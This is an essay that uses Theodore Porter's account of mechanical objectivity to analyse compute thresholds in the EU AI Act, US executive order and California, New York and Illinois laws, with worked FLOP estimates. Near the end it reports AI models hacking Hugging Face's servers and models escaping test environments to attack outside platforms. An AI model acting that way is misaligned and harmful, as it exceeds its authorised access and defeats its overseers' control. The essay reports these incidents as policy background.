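# Porter's mechanical objectivity and numerical thresholds in AI regulation

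## Porter's explanation of why officials rely on numbers

Mechanical objectivity, as the historian of science Theodore Porter uses the term, means deciding by explicit rules, usually numerical, that restrain personal judgement. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued by Princeton University Press in 2020), Porter explains why engineers, accountants and civil servants bind themselves to such rules. Although the book is not about artificial intelligence, its argument bears on an odd feature of AI law. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States worry about what the most capable AI models might do or help people do, yet several of their rules begin to apply at a fixed number of arithmetic operations, 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the American rules.

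A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Here the term refers to a count of steps, not a speed. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare models, and some people have proposed benchmark scores as legal triggers too. Lawmakers care about dangerous capability, and training compute and benchmark scores are both proxies, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for it.

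### Distrust and the fixed rule

In the UCLA profile *Theodore Porter*, Porter traces the habit of deciding by calculation to a political culture that distrusts elites and even, in a way, experts. This reverses the usual explanation, that officials borrowed numbers from the natural sciences, where they had worked so well. In *Ted's Numbers*, a volume for Porter's retirement, Wise, Morgan and colleagues call his thesis that modern democracies appeal to numbers because their bureaucracies are weak "thoroughly counterintuitive."

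Suppose an unelected official has to choose which of two valleys gets a dam. The people in the losing valley will suspect favouritism. Citing long experience won't help, because they doubt the official's judgement. A charge of bias is much harder to press if the official can point to a rule that predates the dispute and a calculation that any competent outsider could repeat. The decision then has at least what Porter calls "the appearance of being fair and impersonal".

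Porter chose the word "appearance" carefully. Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case on its merits, and a rule reduces the discretion that outsiders can see without removing judgement. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) observes that accountants make many decisions that look like routine computation, and that usually only other experts can tell when somebody has broken the rules.

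This protection also limits the official's discretion. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, Porter describes experts who, left to themselves, would have made adjustments and exceptions, but who accepted "a straitjacket of inflexible rules" because sceptical outsiders were watching. Being allowed to depart from a rule is a form of power, and accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to claim it.

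Income tax is Porter's clearest example. A government could let a body of "accountant-kings" set each citizen's tax, and Porter grants that they might do a better job than the tax code. But assessments would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect abuse. So legislatures write rules, accountants look for loopholes, the tax authority issues more rules, and the cycle repeats. On this view, a government may knowingly choose a cruder rule over a more accurate judgement because the public will tolerate the rule.

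Among Porter's examples, the test of statistical significance is probably the closest to a compute threshold. A researcher calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as striking as the one observed, and many fields take the finding seriously only if that probability falls below a level set in advance, commonly 5%. Porter points out that early users of these tests worked in parapsychology, educational psychology and the testing of medical treatments, and that physicists did not lead the way. Outsiders had reasons to be suspicious of all three fields.

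Physicists could manage with disciplinary objectivity, which rests on agreement among trusted experts and needs no fixed rule. In his review *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz (1997) highlights Porter's account of high-energy physicists, who rely on a finely graded knowledge of one another's reliability more than on refereed publication or quantitative technique. This works in a small community whose members know each other, but it does little to help outsiders who can't tell which physicist to believe.

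### Engineers and actuaries under pressure

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds flood defences and navigation works for the federal government. Early in the twentieth century, according to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little reason to standardise them. Members of the congressional committees that oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not check the arithmetic closely. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study the country's major river basins, and the engineers included some figures for benefits and costs in the reports that followed, according to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004).

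The Flood Control Act of 1936 turned the comparison into a legal test. From then on, a flood-control project could be authorised only if the Corps found that its ratio of benefits to costs was greater than one. Porter describes the act as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

The new test gave the Corps's opponents something to attack. Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism, and complained that the Corps had inflated the dams' benefits by ignoring how demand for power varies over the day. Railroads, which competed with canals, made similar complaints about freight. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the engineers explain their sampling, their traffic forecasts and their assumptions about interest rates. They rarely won, Porter writes, but after such questioning the Corps found it very hard to defend its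 discretion.

Rival agencies did more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the arid West, both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive assigned the project according to the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control, but the agencies' methods of calculating benefits gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade. After agencies failed to negotiate a common method, they turned to economic theory for one and recruited academic economists, while the Bureau of the Budget supervised the codification. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, Porter (2007) stresses that cost-benefit analysis was a practical programme of engineers before economists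 joined it.

The assumption about interest rates shows how much room for argument a fixed test can leave. Analysts mark down future benefits by a yearly percentage called the discount rate, r. If a project costs C and yields a benefit B in each year t, its ratio is the sum of B/(1 + r)^t over all the years, divided by C. A hypothetical dam might cost $100 million and yield $5 million a year for fifty years. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are worth about $129 million today, so the dam has a ratio of 1.29 and passes the legal threshold of one. At 7%, they are worth about $69 million, and the dam fails with a ratio of 0.69. Congress still relies on the comparison, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, treats its assumptions as central to which projects go ahead.

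French state engineers faced a similar demand but kept their judgement. In the nineteenth century they were already trying to value the unpriced benefits of public works and compare them with the cost, long before the Corps did so routinely, but they did not let a formula decide for them. According to Rob Hagendijk's review of the book and its reception, Porter's explanation is that the engineers formed a professional elite firmly integrated into a centralised state. The École Polytechnique, founded in 1794, gave the various engineering corps a unity and collective identity they had lacked, according to *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*. Its graduates belonged to the highest stratum of French society, which made it hard for opponents to cast suspicion on the engineers themselves, even when they disputed the figures.

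British actuaries, who calculate what insurers must hold to meet future claims, offered the public a different kind of security, their character as gentlemen. They needed it because life insurance had a bad reputation. Promoters provisionally registered 47 life insurance companies in 1845, and none still existed in 1887. Dickens put a fraudulent insurer in *Martin Chuzzlewit*. When a select committee of Parliament asked in 1853 how the public could rely on the companies' financial reports, Samuel Ingall answered, "I think the best security is the character of the parties giving them." The statistician William Farr assured the same committee that "actuaries are gentlemen". Both remarks appear in the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004), which draws on Porter.

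The actuaries also had a technical case. An insurer's surplus depends on payments and premiums decades away, and estimating them takes informed judgement about future trends as well as past records. Ravetz notes that the actuaries also argued that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly, and that private understandings would serve better than published standards. The inquiry ended well for them. According to *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, written by the editors of their professional journal, the committee's recommendations matched the Institute of Actuaries' own resolutions almost exactly, so far as those resolutions went.

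American accountants made much the same plea in the 1920s and 1930s. Their leaders insisted that accountancy was an art of interpretation and that bare figures often mislead. They largely lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share markets, from dictating everything. Porter attributes the difference to the accountants' standing, because they could not get courts and regulators to trust them.

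### Objections

The book has had more than 40 reviews, and Hagendijk reports that many reviewers liked it while some despised it. One long-standing complaint, especially from the political left, is that quantification amounts to technocracy, because it lets experts take over political decisions. Florin put a version of this to Porter, saying that the professions in the book gained power whenever they claimed objectivity. Porter partly agrees. He accepts that economists are close to power, but calls theirs "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Other people allow it on the assumption that economists merely apply rules, and critics attack them when they act creatively.

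That reply seems right for the economists but incomplete for everyone else. Porter's examples include standard tests in medicine and schools, which shifted power from doctors and teachers to drug regulators and educational administrators. The same number can limit the discretion of an official who answers to a legislature and also give that official more power over a profession, so any analysis has to identify whose discretion it reduces.

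Strong states also quantify, which is a harder problem for Porter's explanation. Porter tells Florin about French mental asylums, which were regulated by a law of 1838. In 1867 the government's inspector-general published tables meant to standardise their statistics. Asylum doctors protested that their institutions were too different to share categories, and the Franco-Prussian War ended the project in 1870. A central ministry pressing forms on provincial doctors hardly looks weak. Porter can answer by narrowing the claim. Porter concedes that where there is money there will be numbers, and distrust isn't needed to explain why accountants count. Distrust explains why a profession has to accept the number without interpretation. The French engineers fit this version well, since they calculated a great deal and still kept the final judgement for themselves.

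The main rival explanation is that numbers are convenient, so the use of a fixed number may have little to do with suspicion. Scientists fought over the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, late in the nineteenth century, but they mostly wanted results that everyone could read. Even people who trust each other completely need common units, and businesses want to know in advance whether a law applies to them.

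The historical comparisons cannot settle the matter alone, because the cases differ in century, country, type of work and relation to the state. The later history of actuaries is also mixed evidence for Porter's explanation. As the profession grew, personal character no longer seemed a sufficient guarantee, and actuaries in several countries adopted written codes. This is roughly what Porter would lead one to expect when the members of a close-knit group no longer know one another. But the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science also recounts that in the late twentieth century, regulators facing insurance and pension systems too complex for detailed rules returned some supervision to actuaries' judgement. Canada did so in 1977, when it required life insurers to appoint a valuation actuary.

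Porter's account also becomes circular, and impossible to refute, if the only evidence that an agency was insecure is that it adopted a number. Evidence of insecurity has to come from somewhere else, such as lawsuits, hostile hearings or a rival agency with its own figures.

### Four expectations for AI rules

If Porter's explanation holds for AI regulation, four things should be true of it. These expectations are this report's extension of Porter's argument to a subject the book does not cover.

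1. Fixed numbers appear where officials are most open to challenge. An agency that expects well-funded companies to contest its decisions, or that has a doubtful mandate, should lean on a threshold more than an agency whose word people accept. Equally rigid numbers from a body that nobody distrusts would count against Porter.

2. Secure experts resist fixed numbers. Specialists with high standing should ask for room to judge each model on its merits, much as Ingall and Farr did for insurers. If they welcome the threshold, or propose it themselves, convenience starts to look like the better explanation.

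3. A number survives although specialists think it a poor measure. The Wissenschaftskolleg (2014), a research institute in Berlin, credits Porter with being among the first to see that the influence of social statistics does not depend only on their reliability. Survival is weaker evidence than it looks, though, since lawmakers may also keep a bad measure because nobody has offered them a usable replacement.

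4. Political conflict moves to how things are counted and where the line sits. For the Corps this meant power demand, freight and interest rates. For AI it would mean disputes over which operations belong in the total for a model, and over whether the line should stand at 10^25 or 10^26. Lobbyists would fight over a merely convenient number as well, so the telling evidence is whether the argument about counting crowds out the argument about danger.

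## How compute thresholds are calculated and written into law

In Porter's history, the US Army engineers calculated a dam's benefit-cost ratio themselves and then had to defend it. Under a compute threshold, the company subject to the rule does the calculation and reports the result to officials. For many language models this takes one line of multiplication, but the company first has to decide what to count.

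### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual approximation for its training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from how training works. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, or four more operations.

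Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. It has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU line of 10^25 and well under half of the American line of 10^26.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released later the same year, has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only about 37 billion of them. With 14.8 trillion training tokens,

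C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below both lines. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25 and put the model well over the EU line, although training never involved most of those operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with total parameters, but only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For other designs, providers estimate the operations actually performed in each pass, so 37 billion is the right figure here.

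Developers can also calculate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved (utilisation). In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40%, it would be 0.86 × 10^23. The guidelines also set a threshold at 10^23, so the assumed utilisation determines whether this model exceeds it.

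*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends requiring both methods, because a large gap between the two estimates could reveal a false report. It also warns that no standard method covers every architecture and way of training.

### What goes into the count

The formula describes a single training run. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, broad body of data. Under recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, the total also includes compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples.

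This matters for newer reasoning models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, built on DeepSeek-V3, used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training. That would put its total at about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter more than the formula gives but still below the EU threshold.

The Commission will follow its guidelines when it enforces the Act, though they do not bind providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 goes into the total. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so generating a trillion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would add roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

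Providers may leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
- safety tests and other evaluations that do not improve the model;
- failed experiments, and research that helps only through what people learned from it;
- the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

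Some of these exclusions have odd effects. If a developer publishes a synthetic dataset, the compute used to generate it drops out of the total, even though the model is unchanged. A distilled model can inherit much of its ability from a parent model whose training compute is left out of the distilled model's count. The Commission also counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, even though low-precision operations take fewer computing resources.

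The estimate may be off by up to 30%, in the provider's best judgement. In the two worked examples, an error of that size would still leave Llama 3.1 405B above 10^25 and DeepSeek-V3 below it. The error could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold only if its reported total is between about 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the higher-risk class. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level.

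A separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to show whether a model is general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright. A model meets this criterion if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several small models used to set the draft figure were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

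This threshold is only indicative. A system that took 10^24 FLOP to train does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities does.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced capabilities could do serious harm across the EU market or to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds unless the affected party shows otherwise.

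Once a model meets the threshold, Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires the provider to test the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Since companies reserve computing capacity in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins.

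With its notification, a provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and asks for evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It does not accept safeguards as a reason, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that need managing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. They stop if the Commission accepts it, but the Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change.

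The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses criteria in Annex XIII such as model size, benchmark results, tool use and number of users. As enacted in 2024, the annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Starting six months after designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new reasons.

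Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a legal measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Article 53 gives the Commission a similar power over the methods of calculation.

The threshold was still 10^25 in late November 2026, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates an amending regulation that the Parliament and Council adopted in May 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, describes that regulation.

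The Commission has been under pressure to raise the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it.

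The Commission interprets "high-impact capabilities" as a level that rises with the best models, so each year the threshold stays at 10^25, a model slightly above it has a stronger case for an exception. The threshold determines which providers must notify the Commission and which start out with the extra duties. Officials decide whether an exception is justified, which smaller models to add, and whether a provider's safety work is good enough. Since August 2026, they have also been able to impose fines.

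### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's October 2023 executive order used compute to decide who had to report to the federal government. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models, including training plans, security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

Section 4.2 of the order set three thresholds. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The third threshold applied to computing clusters, meaning groups of linked machines in one data centre, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

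The cluster threshold is measured in operations per second, while the others are measured in total operations. A cluster running at its full speed of 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run below their peak, so a month is more realistic. The cluster rule could therefore alert officials to the capacity to train a reportable model before anyone had trained one.

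The lower threshold for biology builds a judgement about danger into a fixed rule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that specialised scientific models can pose serious risks after far less training than general language models. Someone had to decide that the threshold for biology should be a thousand times lower, but officials could then apply it without reconsidering the question for each model.

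All three figures were provisional, applying only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. The order required the Secretary to do so after consulting other departments and the intelligence services, and to update the conditions regularly. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

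While the order was in force, the compute thresholds determined who had to report. The Commerce Department could change the thresholds and ask for more information, but the order gave it no power to block a model's release.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, also uses the 10^26 threshold. Its definitions, reproduced by the California Department of Technology, describe a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for many uses) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

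A company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A small firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, treating a covered model as new after more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

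SB 53 combines compute with a revenue test. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Two companies could therefore train identical models and owe different duties because one earns more. The revenue test measures a company's ability to comply and has no direct connection with how dangerous its models are.

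SB 53 is closer to mechanical objectivity than the EU rule. A developer above the threshold cannot avoid the law by arguing that its model is harmless, and officials cannot extend the law to a model below the threshold. Officials still have discretion over enforcement, mainly over whether the state's attorney general should sue.

Only the legislature can change the threshold. The Department of Technology must send it recommendations by January 2027 and every year after. In making them, the department must consider federal and international definitions, the views of outside groups, how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

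New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. That version also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addressed a gap in the EU's method of counting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she announced amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois lawmakers also chose to make developers disclose their safety practices instead of requiring a licence for each model.

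### Why 10^25 and 10^26

The European Commission says the EU threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that reaching it costs tens of millions. Erben and colleagues likewise think lawmakers probably chose 10^25 to match the leading models at the time of drafting. The threshold covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

The executive order gives no reason for 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* groups it with proposals to set the threshold above every model already in use. The threshold was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, and no known model had passed it when the article appeared. The European threshold covered the leading models of 2023, while the American one would cover only their successors. Neither explanation derives the number from evidence about how much training makes a model dangerous.

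Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, partly because of the regulator's workload. They think a threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because officials can properly examine only a limited number. They acknowledge that more efficient training methods might justify a lower threshold, but lowering it would greatly increase the number of models to assess.

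## How well compute and benchmark scores track dangerous capability

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute are generally more dangerous. Researchers have established regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's errors in predicting text, and models that make fewer errors tend to have broader abilities. Ability is less closely tied to danger. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, but they call compute a crude proxy for capability "and an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm".

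### Dangerous models below the threshold

Scaling laws describe a given design and training method, and better methods reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, to use an illustrative rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26/3^t after t years. It would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the EU's 10^25 threshold.

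In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk at all and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what the thresholds are for. They agreed that efficiency gains would weaken the link between compute and risk, but thought this might happen gradually.

Distillation can also keep a model under the threshold, because the EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the parent model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually took only about 1% of the compute used for pre-training. At those rates, a model that used 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP in total, including fine-tuning, could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and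 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

They nevertheless recommended counting only pre-training, partly because the rest of training used so little compute. That advice is now outdated, because developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The EU instead adds all training compute together. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training and reasoning training turn compute into capability at different rates, so two models with equal totals may have unequal abilities. Reasoning training also lets a model work longer on each question, and a training threshold doesn't count the compute it uses then.

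### The growing number above it

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year as companies buy more chips. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They fitted their forecast to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, leaving out 2024 because its data were probably incomplete.

They began with the total compute available for AI work, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. One analysis of chip supply and investment implied 3.4-fold growth, while the historical trend in training compute was 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for an average of (3 × 3.4 + 6.3)/4 ≈ 4.1. They then assigned 40% of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

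Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in past years. In 2023 the largest model was Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it accounted for about 90% of the compute, or 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough to train two models with as much compute as Gemini Ultra, or 24 with a tenth as much. The simulation draws models at random from each size band until the band's compute runs out, which is one reason the forecast is a wide range.

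Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, they expect between 45 and 148 (90% interval), with a median of 81. When they wrote, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded the lower threshold and two exceeded the higher one. Some of the models in the forecast will never reach the EU market, so the Commission's workload should be smaller than these totals imply. However, the database they used leaves out obscure models, and the forecast does not count modified versions.

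Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, the median forecast would be only 14 to 16 new models a year, which fits the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues think officials can examine properly. But a company could not tell in advance whether the law would apply to it, because that would depend on what its rivals were training. Models would also drop out of scope as the largest training runs grew, even though they were no safer than before.

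### Figures that developers keep private

A moving threshold would also require someone to know the size of the largest training run, and recent figures differ by a factor of ten or more. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, arguing that leading models use about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

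Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took much less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning.

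Both statements could be true. "Most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN, and other companies may train less efficiently. But even careful outside estimates can be wrong. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 series, and after the disclosure he concluded that several of those models were probably below 10^26. His estimate had put them well inside the scope of California's SB 53, while Anthropic's figure apparently puts them outside it. Such errors also affect databases like the one Kumar and Manning used, since figures for closed models are often estimates.

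The usual formula for training compute needs only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, but developers generally keep both secret. McCandlish acknowledges that labs withhold compute figures for competitive reasons and that disclosure has a downside for Anthropic, but gives no figure for any particular model. Critics of a compute figure have to take the developer's word for the inputs, whereas the power companies and railroads in Porter's history could challenge the Army engineers' assumptions.

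Each figure also suits the policy of the person who gave it. If leading models use 10^27, the EU's threshold of 10^25 looks far too low, and Erben and colleagues want to raise it to 10^26, the threshold in SB 53. That threshold looks too high if frontier models use less than 10^26, and Anthropic has proposed since June 2026 lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

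In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to an account quoted by a California Assembly committee. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law, SB 53, did not cover the attack. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold. That may not be the only reason, because SB 53 as enacted treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

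California's government addressed the wider problem that November in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked outside platforms as background for the proposals. The report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. Standards for every company could cover models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but they would also bring back the problem thresholds were meant to solve, how to avoid examining every company.

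### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer most of these criticisms by arguing that compute should only select models for closer examination, and that regulators should then base their requirements on tests of the model. They argue that compute has practical advantages for this selection that better measures of risk lack. A developer can estimate it before training starts, the calculation takes little effort, and a cloud provider could confirm it without learning how the model works. Because training cost rises with compute, a high threshold also exempts developers who could not afford the testing.

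Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a similar case in 2024, after Governor Gavin Newsom asked whether California should assess actual risks regardless of compute. Without a compute filter, measuring danger directly would mean running expensive tests on thousands of models, nearly all of them harmless. User counts can't replace that filter because they are known only after release, when the damage may already have happened.

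When a compute threshold leads only to a test, wrongly including a harmless model is a minor problem, because the developer loses only some time and money. It is a more serious problem in the EU, where the developer of a model above the threshold has the full set of duties until the Commission accepts an exception.

Defending compute thresholds as a filter hardly addresses the problem of dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody is obliged to test them. Transformer reported in 2024 that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this pattern is no longer reliable. Less compute usually means less ability, but only while the architecture and training algorithm stay the same, so this relationship doesn't make the filter hard to evade. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to update the thresholds and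 add other measures if scaling laws ceased to hold, so their defence depends on regulators being able and willing to do so.

One remedy is to cover any model whose abilities match those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge". The Commission's power to designate smaller models works similarly. SB 53 has no equivalent. According to a 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee, its sponsors narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold.

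*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state, argued that static thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to the law firm FBM's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The report recommended a more flexible approach that compares models by their emerging abilities, the access they offer, their field of use and their behaviour in adversarial tests. A small model that helps to design malware would then attract scrutiny, while a large one used only for business analytics might not.

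An assessment that weighs several factors describes danger better than a numerical threshold does. But it is a poor first filter, because officials would have to know a good deal about a model before deciding whether to look at it. It would also give them much more discretion, since two competent assessors could weigh the same factors differently.

### Benchmark scores as triggers

A benchmark score could be a compromise because it is a fixed number that measures what a model can do. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists benchmark results among the grounds for designating a model but sets no threshold, so officials have to decide which tests count and what score is too high.

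Writing a benchmark score into law would be awkward because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when the benchmark appeared in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

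A law that applied to models scoring at least, say, 50% on FrontierMath would have gone from covering no models to covering all the leading ones within fourteen months. Lawmakers who then wanted to cover only the most advanced models would need a different test, because only 2.4 percentage points remain before 100%. With compute, they can just raise the threshold. FrontierMath also measures only mathematics, so even a perfect score is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

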